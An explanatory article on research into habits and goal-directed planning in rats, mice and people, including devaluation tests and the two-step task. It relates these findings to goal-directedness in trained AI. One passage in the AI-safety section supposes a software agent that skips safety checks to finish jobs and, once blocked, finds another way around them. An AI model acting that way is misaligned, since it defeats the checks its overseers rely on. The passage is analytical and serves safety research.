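# What research on human planning and habit predicts about goal-directedness in trained AI

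## What does it mean for behaviour to be goal-directed?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on what an action leads to and on how much the agent currently wants that outcome. Psychologists contrast it with habit, a response that a situation triggers because it was repeated or rewarded in the past, regardless of its outcome now. People show both. Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* gives the example of someone who has moved house and can plan a new route home from work, but may turn towards the old address while chatting to a friend.

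Psychologists have studied this contrast in animals and people for more than forty years. In 2005 neuroscientists restated it in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning, so the older evidence may help AI safety researchers understand which training conditions lead an artificial agent to represent a goal and choose actions by predicting whether they will achieve it. Few researchers have directly applied the evidence from animals to machines, and much of the connection rests on inference.

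### The devaluation test

Outcome devaluation is the usual way to tell a goal-directed action from a habit. In a common design, a hungry rat learns to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar. The experimenters take the levers away, let the rat eat one of the foods, and then make the rat ill, repeating this until it refuses that food. Then they put the levers back and count how often the rat presses each one, without delivering any food.

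If the rat now presses less on the lever for the spoiled food and keeps pressing the other, it must have learned which lever gave which food and combined that knowledge with its new dislike. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) defines goal-directed action in terms of a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the result. If the rat presses both levers equally, its pressing does not depend on the food's current value to it, and psychologists call the pressing a habit. A drop on both levers is weak evidence either way, because a rat that feels full or unwell may press less for any food.

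The test must be run without food, because a rat that pressed, received the pellet it now dislikes and then stopped could have learned to stop during the test itself. The levers are also absent when the rat is made ill, so illness never follows a press and cannot discourage pressing directly.

Adams and Dickinson ran an early version in 1981 with a single lever. As Perez and Dickinson recount, the rats earned one type of pellet by pressing the lever and received another type without pressing. Rats with an aversion to the earned pellet later pressed less than rats with an aversion to the other type. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. Other researchers have since found the effect in monkeys and humans.

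### When practice produces habit

Long training can make lever pressing insensitive to devaluation of the reward. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) replicated this effect in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. Their 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same initial training, some mice had two days and others seven on a schedule in which a new reward became available every 30 seconds on average. Both groups were then allowed to drink freely for 45 minutes before a ten-minute test without rewards. On one day they drank the flavour they had worked for, and on another day the alternative, which controlled for general fullness. The mice with two days on the schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while those with seven days pressed about as much on both test days.

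An experiment can find that animals are insensitive to devaluation simply because it failed to detect an effect. It helps, then, that Manusky and colleagues restored sensitivity in overtrained mice by suppressing activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. Drummond and Niv also describe the opposite result, in which damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the rat brain, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

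The amount of practice is only part of the explanation. Kosaki and Dickinson trained one group of rats on two levers for two foods, and another group on one lever with the second food arriving free at the same rate. According to Perez and Dickinson, only the two-lever rats stayed sensitive to devaluation, even when tested with a single lever. Laboratories now choose their designs accordingly. The rats in *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* normally worked two levers for two foods, but the researchers switched to a single lever when they wanted to produce habits.

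The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how often it responds and how much reward it gets. A rat that presses a lever at a steady high rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. Dickinson and colleagues tested this idea by comparing two reward schedules. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so faster pressing earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available again only after some time, as nectar does, so beyond a certain rate extra presses earn almost nothing. The researchers matched the schedules for reward per press in one comparison and for reward per minute in another. In both, devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats.

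An animal's behaviour can be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. It seems that the first step was habitual, while the second depended on how much the rats valued the food.

### Stored values and computed values

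Reinforcement learning describes such tasks with a handful of terms. A state is the situation the agent is in, for example facing the lever with an empty food tray. An action is something the agent can do there. Reward is a number that measures how good the immediate result is, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Value is the total reward the agent can expect in the long run:

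$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots \mid s,a,\pi\,\right]$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The terms $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are the rewards at successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

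An agent can choose its actions in two ways. Model-free choice relies on stored values or tendencies learned from past reward, without predicting consequences. After each action, a typical model-free learner adds the reward it received to the stored value of the state it has reached, and compares this total with the value it had expected. It then moves its earlier estimate a little towards the total. Model-based choice relies on a learned model of how actions change the world. The agent uses the model to predict where possible sequences of actions would lead, adds up the rewards each would bring, and picks the sequence with the highest total.

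The lever task shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and there is no discounting. Pressing the lever delivers a pellet to the tray, and the rat then goes to the tray and eats it, so both methods give pressing a value of 1. Now illness lowers the pellet's worth to 0. A model-based agent works through the sequence from press to tray to pellet and now values pressing at 0. A model-free agent still values pressing at 1, because it relies on a cached value, a stored estimate of future reward that only further experience can change. The cached value is a single number that doesn't record which food it came from, so the agent cannot subtract the part due to the pellet. The lack of food during the test will lower the cached value, but it will do so equally for both levers.

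Devaluation is one form of reward revaluation, a test that changes what an outcome is worth and checks whether choices leading to it change immediately. Transition revaluation instead changes which outcome an action leads to. A driver who hears that a road is closed and plans a new route before setting out passes this test, while a driver with only cached values has to reach the roadblock before changing route. Manusky and colleagues ran a similar test in which mice received a reward every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the timer. Overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so earned less. Strictly, this measured relearning, because the mice experienced the new rule by acting under it.

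Because cached values resemble habits, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain contains both a model-free and a model-based controller. They mapped habit onto model-free learning because a cached value stays the same when the outcome loses its value, and goal-directed control onto model-based search because a new prediction takes that loss into account. The mapping also gave mathematical form to an old dispute between Edward Thorndike, who held that reward strengthens links between situations and responses, and Edward Tolman, who held that animals learn maps of what leads to what. It has guided much of the work since, including the two-step task used with people, although Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*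 that habits may involve no stored values.

### Training algorithm, run-time computation and behaviour

In this psychological work, "model-free" describes how an animal makes a choice. In AI the same word usually describes how a system was trained. For a small table of cached values the difference hardly matters, because looking up the table is all the agent can do. For a large neural network it matters a good deal, and three things need separate names:

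- The training algorithm is the rule that changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A model-free algorithm changes them using experienced reward, without consulting a model of the environment.
- The run-time computation is what the trained network computes when it acts. It may be close to a lookup, or it may involve predicting and comparing consequences.
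- The observed behaviour is the sequence of actions that anyone watching can record.

A model-free training algorithm can produce a network that plans at run time. Training favours whatever internal computation increases reward, and in some tasks planning ahead does. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) reports such a network for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game, yet it solved considerably more levels when the researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move.

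That result is still behavioural, and a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same type. They could read from its internal activity where it was going to push boxes later in the level, and they could make it carry out a different plan by altering that activity. This is much stronger evidence that the network plans.

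Conversely, some algorithms use a model of the environment only during training, and the resulting agent may act from stored responses.

Behaviour alone does not show what an animal or a trained AI computes when it acts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one by searching through possible continuations and the other by looking up moves in a giant table. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) likewise notes that the same action may come from goal-directed control, habit or both. Devaluation separates the two in rats because the change in worth is new to them, but a trained network may have practised such changes already. For example, a delivery robot might receive the requested room as part of its input and have practised thousands of requests. When the request changes,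 it heads for the new room at once. It might be predicting where each corridor leads, or it might have a stored response for each pairing of corridor and request. Its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that it follows the current goal, but the test does not show how the robot chooses.

The narrower term "explicitly goal-directed" describes an agent that represents an outcome internally, predicts which actions will lead to it, and chooses its actions based on those predictions. Testing whether a system fits this description requires evidence about its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that current behavioural and mechanistic methods both have conceptual problems.

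### Why the difference matters for AI safety

An explicitly goal-directed agent can find new routes to its goal in situations its training didn't cover. Suppose developers reward a software agent for finishing jobs, discover that it has been skipping safety checks to do so, and block that shortcut. An agent with only cached responses will tend to get stuck until more training changes them. An agent that represents the finished job as an outcome may find another way around the checks, possibly one that nobody thought to test. This is an inference from the definitions, and the animal experiments do not establish it for software. If it is right, good behaviour in training is weaker evidence that a goal-directed agent will behave well elsewhere, because its behaviour there depends on which goal it represents. Cached responses are also risky, because an agent may continue a routine after its result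 has become harmful, much as an overtrained rat keeps working for food it would refuse to eat.

Failure is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that consistently misses a goal may simply lack the ability to reach it.

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, asked in the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* whether the psychologists' distinction already captures what safety researchers mean by goal-directed. He was referring to Shah's suggestion that an agent is goal-directed if you can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. Shimi thought this was close to model-based choice but was unsure whether the two were the same.

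Shah replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed but that powerful model-free ones usually are too. He gave the examples of OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, and AlphaZero with its tree search removed. These game-playing systems are good evidence that training without a model can produce capable pursuit of a goal. But "model-free" in Shah's reply refers to the training, so the examples don't settle whether the networks were predicting consequences as they played. He also mentioned a program that escapes simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall, which seemed to him somewhat goal-directed even though he could find no model in it. The devaluation test would classify the program as not goal-directed, because it would keep following the wall after the exit had lost all value.

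Shah doubted that a sharp line separates habitual from goal-directed cognition, and preferred to think of a smooth spectrum between them. Drummond and Niv describe a mixture that would fall somewhere on this spectrum, in which a chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by experience instead of mentally playing the game out to its end.

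## How does the two-step task separate planning from habit?

In the two-step task, people play a game where they make two choices in a row to win money. People who plan should react differently to certain events in the game than people who repeat whatever paid, so researchers can estimate how much a person relies on each strategy. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task six years after Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain contains both a model-free and a model-based controller.

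The two-step task grew out of the devaluation test, which usually changes an outcome's value only once. In the two-step task, the outcomes' values change slightly on every trial, and researchers check each time whether the person's first-step choice changes to match. Each person is therefore tested about 200 times.

### The game

On each trial, the person first picks one of two options, which Daw and colleagues marked with Tibetan characters that meant nothing to the participants. That choice leads to one of two second screens, here called pink and blue after their colours. Each screen offers two more options, and the person's choice there either pays or does not.

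Choice 1 leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen 30% of the time. Choice 2 reverses these chances. The transition chances stay fixed, but the chance that each of the four final options pays changes throughout the task. After every trial, the computer adds a small random amount to each option's chance of paying (with a standard deviation of 0.025) and keeps it between 0.25 and 0.75. An option that pays well early on may pay poorly fifty trials later, so people have to keep learning. The researchers also expected the constant change to keep people planning, and they found no significant drift towards habit during the session.

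The experimenters told the participants that the chances of payment would change, that the transition chances would not, and that each first option led mainly to one of the two screens. They did not say which option led to which screen. Everyone practised for 50 trials with other symbols and then played 201 trials in a brain scanner, with two seconds for each choice.

The rare transitions separate planning from habit. Suppose a person picks choice 1, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition, and wins there. A planner now has reason to switch to choice 2, which leads to the blue screen more often. Someone acting from habit registers only that choice 1 came before the money, and will pick it again. If choice 1 always led to the same screen, both people would repeat it after a win, and the researchers could not tell them apart.

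### The two learners and their mixture

To measure the two influences, Daw and colleagues wrote each one down as a learning algorithm and fitted the pair to people's choices. Both algorithms learn the final options in the same way. If $r$ is 1 for a payment and 0 for none, the value of the option $a_2$ picked on screen $s_2$ changes by

$$Q(s_2,a_2)\leftarrow Q(s_2,a_2)+\alpha\,\delta_2,\qquad \delta_2=r-Q(s_2,a_2).$$

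The term $\delta_2$ is a reward prediction error, the reward the person received minus the reward they expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old value.

The algorithms differ in how they value the first choice, $a_1$. The model-free learner keeps a cached value for it and updates that value from experience:

$$Q_{MF}(a_1)\leftarrow Q_{MF}(a_1)+\alpha\,\delta_1+\alpha\lambda\,\delta_2,\qquad \delta_1=Q(s_2,a_2)-Q_{MF}(a_1).$$

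Both prediction errors use the values from before the trial's payment. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the payment directly affects the value of the first choice. At $\lambda=1$ the rule moves the first choice's old value part of the way towards the payment. At $\lambda=0$ the first choice learns only from the value already stored for the second option, so a win does not affect it until a later trial. The rule does not depend on whether the transition was common or rare.

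The model-based learner keeps no cached value for the first choice. It looks one step ahead and works the value out afresh on each trial:

$$Q_{MB}(a_1)=P(\text{pink}\mid a_1)\max_a Q(\text{pink},a)+P(\text{blue}\mid a_1)\max_a Q(\text{blue},a).$$

To value a first option, a planner takes the value of the best option on each second screen and weights it by the chance of reaching that screen. Daw and colleagues assumed that people use the transitions they have seen so far to decide which first option leads mainly to which screen. This fitted the choices better than assuming that people estimate the chances gradually.

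A weight $w$ then combines the two values:

$$Q_{net}(a_1)=w\,Q_{MB}(a_1)+(1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a_1).$$

A person with $w=1$ is purely model-based and a person with $w=0$ purely model-free. Because people do not always pick the option they value most, a last formula turns values into probabilities:

$$P(a_1)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_{net}(a_1)}}{\sum_{a}e^{\beta Q_{net}(a)}}.$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the person takes the option with the higher value. The fitted version also gives a small bonus to the first-stage option the person took on the previous trial, because people tend to repeat their first choice whether or not they won.

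### One trial worked through

Suppose that every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1. The player makes choice 1, a rare transition leads to the blue screen, and the option the player picks there gives a reward.

The prediction error for the payment is $1-0.5=0.5$, so the value of the winning blue option rises to $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. The first-stage error $\delta_1$ is zero because both values in it were 0.5, so only the payment changes the model-free value of choice 1, raising it to 0.75 as well. Choice 2 stays at 0.5, so the model-free learner repeats choice 1.

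The model-based learner now has a blue screen worth 0.75 and a pink screen worth 0.5. Its values for the two first choices are

$$Q_{MB}(1)=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.75=0.575,$$
$$Q_{MB}(2)=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.75=0.675.$$

It switches to choice 2.

With $w=0.5$, choice 1 is worth $0.5\times0.575+0.5\times0.75=0.6625$ and choice 2 is worth $0.5\times0.675+0.5\times0.5=0.5875$. The mixture favours staying with choice 1, even though half its weight is on planning. Choice 1's model-free value is higher by 0.25, while choice 2's model-based value is higher by only 0.10, so $w$ must exceed about 0.71 for the mixture to favour switching.

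A person who repeats choice 1 here may therefore still be planning to some extent. The evidence for this is how often people repeat the choice. With $\beta=5$ and no bonus for repetition, the model-free learner would take choice 1 again 78% of the time, the model-based learner 38%, and the equal mixture 59%.

### The stay-probability plot

Researchers usually show results from the task as a bar chart. They sort trials into four groups, according to whether the previous trial ended in a reward and whether its transition was common or rare. Each bar shows the share of trials in one group on which people repeated their first choice from the previous trial.

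| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, payment | stays more | stays more |
| Rare transition, payment | stays more | stays less |
| Common transition, no payment | stays less | stays less |
| Rare transition, no payment | stays less | stays more |

A purely model-free player is more likely to repeat its first-stage choice after a reward than after no reward, whether the transition was common or rare. A purely model-based player shows the same pattern after a common transition but the opposite pattern after a rare one. Statisticians call the model-free pattern a main effect of reward and the model-based pattern an interaction between reward and transition.

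The last row follows the same logic as the worked trial. If choice 1 led to the blue screen by chance and the option there failed, the blue screen looks worse. Choice 2 usually leads there, so choice 1 becomes the better pick. The failure affects the model-based learner only if it lowers the value of the best option on that screen, because the look-ahead ignores the other option. In the worked trial, a failure would have left both first choices at 0.5. Later in a session, people have usually settled on the option they think best, so the pattern in the table appears on average.

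The plot is appealing partly because it requires almost no theory about how people learn. But it uses only the previous trial, and some strategies that don't involve looking ahead can produce the same pattern as planning.

### What people did

The 17 participants showed both patterns. They repeated a first choice more often after a payment, as a model-free learner would, but the payment's effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Both effects were highly significant across the group.

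Daw and colleagues found a reliable effect of reward in 14 people and a reliable interaction in ten. Seven people had both, which is evidence that the average did not arise simply from mixing people who only planned with people who only repeated rewarded choices. The others may still have relied on just one of the two.

The median fitted $w$ was 0.39, with the middle half of the group between 0.29 and 0.59. The median $\lambda$ was 0.57, so the payment and the stored value of the second option both seem to have shaped the model-free value of the first choice. Across the group, the mixture explained the choices better than either learner alone. When each person was tested separately, it did significantly better than the purely model-based learner for 14 people, but better than the purely model-free learner for only five. This small experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people in general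 plan in the task than that any particular participant did.

The fitted model treats each person as blending the two values in fixed proportions on every choice, so a weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned on 39% of trials. But someone who planned on some trials and used cached values on the rest could produce similar averages.

### A mixed signal in the striatum

Daw and colleagues also scanned participants' brains during the task to test an assumption about the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. Earlier studies had found that activity there rises and falls with reward prediction errors, and the standard account attributed this signal to a separate model-free learner. If that were right, the signal should not depend on the transition probabilities, even in people whose choices did.

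The researchers calculated the prediction error that each learner would have had at each moment of the game. The model-free errors matched activity in the ventral striatum, as expected. Adding the difference between the model-based and model-free errors improved the match, so the signal seemed to contain some model-based prediction too. People whose signal had a larger model-based share also tended to have a higher $w$ in their choices, although the correlation accounted for only about 28% of the variation between people.

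A second analysis, of activity at the start of each trial, gave a less clear result. Activity was higher when the same choice had just been rewarded, but across the group it did not depend reliably on the transition. The size of that dependence again correlated with each person's $w$, though such correlations are imprecise with 17 people. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which reflects several sources of activity, so the model-based part of the signal may not come from dopamine, the chemical researchers most often link to prediction errors.

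Daw and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of learning are probably more integrated than the idea of separate controllers had implied. They suggested that predictions from a model might train the model-free system, which would then store the results of planning and act on them later without planning again. A person's choices might then look well planned even though the person predicted nothing when making them.

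### Working memory and the cost of looking ahead

The model-based learner has to combine transition probabilities with the current values of the final options before every first choice, while the model-free learner only looks up two cached values. If people do the extra computation, a second task that occupies their working memory should interfere with planning more than with looking up cached values.

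Otto and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, tested this by giving people a demanding second task during the game. People relied more on model-free choice when doing both tasks. This reliance changed from trial to trial with the demands of the second task, so it is not just a fixed trait of the person.

Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, repeated the test with 22 people new to the game. In some blocks of trials, two numbers appeared above the first options, one larger in print and one larger in value. At the end of each of these trials, players saw the word "size" or "value" and had to indicate which side had held the larger number in that sense, so they had to remember both numbers while making both choices. On their first day, $w$ averaged 0.12 lower in the blocks with numbers (95% confidence interval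 0.03 to 0.21).

A fall in $w$ could mean less planning or more reliance on cached values, since $w$ only measures one relative to the other. To find out which, Economides and colleagues separately analyzed how the previous three trials affected each choice. When people had to remember the numbers, the model-based influence was weaker and the model-free influence did not change significantly. The extra load in this experiment seems to have impaired planning without strengthening habits.

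The same study found that the effect can disappear with practice. Another 23 people played the two-step game without the number task for two days, then did both tasks on the third. Their $w$ was about the same with and without the numbers. They got 83% of the number questions right, compared with 82% for the beginners, so they had not simply neglected the second task. In the lever experiments, long practice often made animals insensitive to the value of the outcome, but here the planner's pattern remained after practice and became easier to keep up while doing something else. Economides and colleagues think the look-ahead may have become more efficient, but they also consider that trained players may do the calculation at the end of a trial and store the answer for the next one.

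*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, which compared several laboratory measures of habit, found more model-based control in people with a larger working-memory capacity, with a correlation of 0.41. The paper treats this as a weakness of the two-step task, since a measure of habit should ideally not depend so much on a different ability. The correlation also suggests that working memory supports planning, but the experiments with a second task are better evidence of this because the researchers changed the load on working memory themselves.

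### How researchers read the result

Many psychologists and neuroscientists took the mixture of patterns as evidence that people have both of the controllers proposed in 2005, and used $w$ to measure the balance between them. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, tasks of this kind separate model-based from model-free choice in people as sharply as animal experiments separate goal-directed action from habit. The review also describes a related experiment in which Gläscher and colleagues taught people where each choice led before telling them what the final outcomes were worth. People chose sensibly immediately, which cached values could not explain because nobody had yet earned anything. Their reliance on the model then fell quickly as they played.

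By 2019, researchers widely regarded the task as a gold standard for measuring the two contributions, according to Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, who were testing how stable its measures are. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that researchers also commonly treated the model-free share as a stand-in for habit and the model-based share as a stand-in for goal-directed control. Experiments with the task found both patterns in people's choices, but the link to habit is an interpretation that depends on the 2005 theory.

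*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes one of the task's many later variants, by Doll and colleagues, which has two starting screens and no rare transitions. Each first choice always leads to one particular second screen. A planner who learns something new about a second screen can use it from either starting screen, whereas a model-free learner has to learn the value of each starting option separately. Kool and colleagues found in simulations that planners earn no more than model-free players in the original task, but they still considered that task a useful measure of the balance between planning and model-free learning.

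Researchers were still adapting the task in 2026. In that year's *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, 92 people chose spaceships that flew to planets with changing rewards. Other researchers have given versions of the task to artificial neural networks.

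## When do people plan, and when is it worth the effort?

People plan in the original two-step task even though planning doesn't help them win more often. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated the task with a planner and a model-free learner, each tuned to win as often as it could. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both did about as well as a player that chose at random at the first step and learned only which final options were rewarded.

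Akam and colleagues then simplified the game. Common transitions happened 80% of the time instead of 70%, and each second screen had only one option. One of these screens gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped between them from time to time. Now the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. The researchers made these changes with animals in mind, because animals often abandon a demanding strategy if it earns little more than a simple one, such as always choosing the same option.

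### Why planning earned so little

Kool and colleagues, whose simulations covered a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, traced the lack of benefit in the original task to five features of the game:

1. The final options are too similar. Their chances of paying differ by only about 17 percentage points on average, so a better choice gains little.
2. The chances of payment change so slowly that cached values can keep up with them.
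3. Rare transitions take a planner to the wrong screen 30% of the time.
4. Each second screen offers two options, and one of them is often fairly good. It therefore matters less which screen the player reaches.
5. Each trial ends in a win or nothing, which gives little information about an option's chance of paying. The planner has to work from poor estimates.

Changing any one of these features made little difference. Changing all five made the simulated link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

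The simulated players were reinforcement learners, so the result may also apply to artificial agents. If planning brings no extra reward in a task, training a network on that reward should do little to favour planning. This is an inference, since Kool and colleagues did not train any networks.

### Do people plan more when it pays?

Kool and colleagues built a new game with all five changes and compared it with the original. Each trial began on one of two starting screens, each with its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. A single alien on each planet gave between −4 and +5 points, and these amounts changed quickly. As in the variant by Doll and colleagues, only a planner could apply what it learned from one starting screen to the other.

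The analysis included 381 people, about half in each game, who each played 125 trials. The median $w$, the weight on model-based values, was 0.27 in the original game and 0.48 in the new one. People with a higher $w$ earned more points in the new game, with a correlation of 0.55. In the original game the correlation was 0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance. After adjusting for each player's luck with the rewards on offer, going from no planning to full planning was associated with about half a point more per trial in the new game and a hundredth of a point more in the original.

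People may therefore weigh the reward from planning against the effort it takes. Kool and colleagues pointed out that simpler explanations are possible, because the new game also had reliable transitions and the risk of losing points. Either feature might prompt people to plan without making that comparison. The two games also measure planning from different patterns of choice, so their values of $w$ are not perfectly comparable.

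It remains unclear why people plan at all in the original game. Kool and colleagues suggested that people may expect planning to improve their results because it usually does in everyday life. Alternatively, players may assume they are supposed to use the transitions because they were given so much instruction about them.

### Theories of arbitration

Arbitration is the process that determines how much a choice depends on planning and how much on stored values. Daw and colleagues, who proposed the two controllers in 2005, suggested that the one with the less uncertain estimates controls the choice. Early in training this is the planner, because it makes better use of each experience. A rat that has seen a lever deliver pellets a few times can combine this with what else it knows about pellets, whereas stored values need many trials to become accurate. After long training in a stable environment,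 the stored values are accurate, while planning still relies on shortcuts that introduce errors. Control then passes to the stored values, and the animal behaves habitually.

Planning also takes time, during which the animal could be earning rewards. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built their theory around this cost. They assumed that the habitual system stores a range of likely values for each action, and that the animal plans only when

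$$\mathrm{VPI}(a)>\bar{R}\,\tau.$$

The left side is the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the exact value of action $a$. On the right, $\bar{R}$ is the reward the animal has recently earned per second and $\tau$ is the number of seconds planning takes. An animal earning rewards quickly should therefore plan less.

Knowing an action's exact value helps only if it could change the choice, which is likely when the ranges of plausible values for two actions overlap. Practice usually narrows these ranges until one action is clearly better, and then planning stops. But if two actions are equally good, their ranges keep overlapping, and the theory predicts that the animal will keep planning even after long training. This fits Kosaki and Dickinson's finding that rats trained to press two levers for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation.

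Rats in mazes also behave as if planning takes time. At a junction they often stop and turn their heads towards one path and then the other before choosing. They do this much less after long training, which researchers have interpreted as a shift from planning to habit.

A weakness of the theory is that the decision to plan depends entirely on the stored values. Suppose a person is told that a familiar outcome has changed. The stored ranges remain narrow, so under the theory nothing prompts the person to plan, even though planning would now be much more accurate than habit. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray acknowledged that their rule can go wrong in such cases.

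### The value of computation

Researchers in computer science and psychology have developed a more general version of the same idea. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of that thinking:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_c(a)\right]-\max_a Q(a)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

Here $c$ is a piece of thinking, such as looking one move further ahead. $Q(a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of action $a$, and $Q_c(a)$ is its estimate after doing $c$. The agent does not yet know what it will conclude, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible conclusions.

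Suppose a driver can take one of two routes. Route A is worth 10 points, and route B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, for an average of 8. Without further thought, the driver takes route A and gets 10. A few seconds' thought would reveal route B's value, and the driver would switch to B if it were worth 12 and stay with A if it were worth 4. The average result would then be $0.5\times12+0.5\times10=11$, an improvement of 1 point.

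If thinking takes two seconds and the driver could otherwise earn 0.3 points per second, the driver gives up 0.6 points by thinking. The value of computation is then 0.4, so thinking is worthwhile. At 0.8 points per second, the driver would give up 1.6 points and should take route A without thinking. Higher stakes favour thinking. If both routes were worth ten times as much and the driver still gave up 0.6 points, the value of computation would be 9.4.

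Now suppose experience has narrowed the value of route B to either 7 or 9. Thinking would still make the driver's estimate more accurate, but it could no longer change the choice, so it isn't worth any effort.

Working out whether thinking is worthwhile also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a chess player who must decide whether to keep examining a pawn move, consider a bishop move instead, or save time for later in the game. Finding the best sequence of thoughts can be harder than finding a good move. One remedy is to estimate only the immediate benefit of the next computation. Programs that do this have planned better than programs that make no such estimate.

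Psychologists call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to how detailed a plan should be. Someone packing for a flight needs to plan the trip to the airport, but can leave the walk to the gate until later. In this theory, people choose the plan with the highest expected reward minus a weighted penalty for planning. The penalty increases with how precisely the plan specifies what to do at each future point, measured relative to acting at random.

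The theory was tested by timing 50 people before their first move in each of 50 small mazes. People tended to wait longer in mazes where the theory predicted that the initial plan would take more effort. The predicted effort explained about 12% of the variation in waiting time between mazes, so most of that variation must have other causes. The number of positions that a standard search program examined explained almost none of the variation.

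Response times are harder to explain in the original two-step task. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of mental effort to 23 people's choices. The model explained their response times at the second step but not at the first, where people would have to plan ahead. The researchers thought the task's design was the likely reason it failed there.

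### Planning a few steps, then using stored values

A person does not have to choose between planning to the end and not planning at all. As with the chess player who looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position by experience, planning can stop partway. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, called this strategy "plan-until-habit". If the agent looks $k$ steps ahead, it values an action as

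$$Q(s,a)=r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1}+\gamma^k Q_{habit}(s',a').$$

The agent predicts the rewards $r_0$ to $r_{k-1}$ with its model of the world. For later rewards it uses $Q_{habit}(s',a')$, the cached value of the next action $a'$ in the state $s'$ where its planning stops. When outcomes are uncertain, it averages over them. With $k=0$ the agent relies entirely on cached values, and with a large enough $k$ it relies entirely on planning.

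The ordinary two-step task has too few steps to reveal such a strategy, so the researchers added a third. Players made two choices, each followed by a common transition 70% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time, and arrived at one of four final screens. Only one screen held a reward at any time, and the reward moved to another screen at random after about five trials. A rare transition at the second step took the player to a final screen that was easier to reach from the other side of the game.

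The number of steps a person plans should affect whether they repeat their first choice after winning:

| Transitions on the winning trial | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses cached values | Uses only cached values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | repeats | repeats | repeats |
| Common, then rare | switches | repeats | repeats |
| Rare, then common | switches | switches | repeats |
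| Rare, then rare | repeats | switches | repeats |

Thirty students played the game, half with two seconds for each choice and half with 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit explained the first choices best, with no need for a purely habitual strategy. The hurried group relied less on planning both steps and more on planning one step and then using cached values. Planning one step without cached values could not explain this, because the first step offered no reward and both options would have looked worthless.

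The groups were small, and the hurried students played more trials (500 compared with 350), so practice might explain some of the difference. Plan-until-habit was no stronger in the hurried group after trials without a reward, so one comparison did not show the expected effect.

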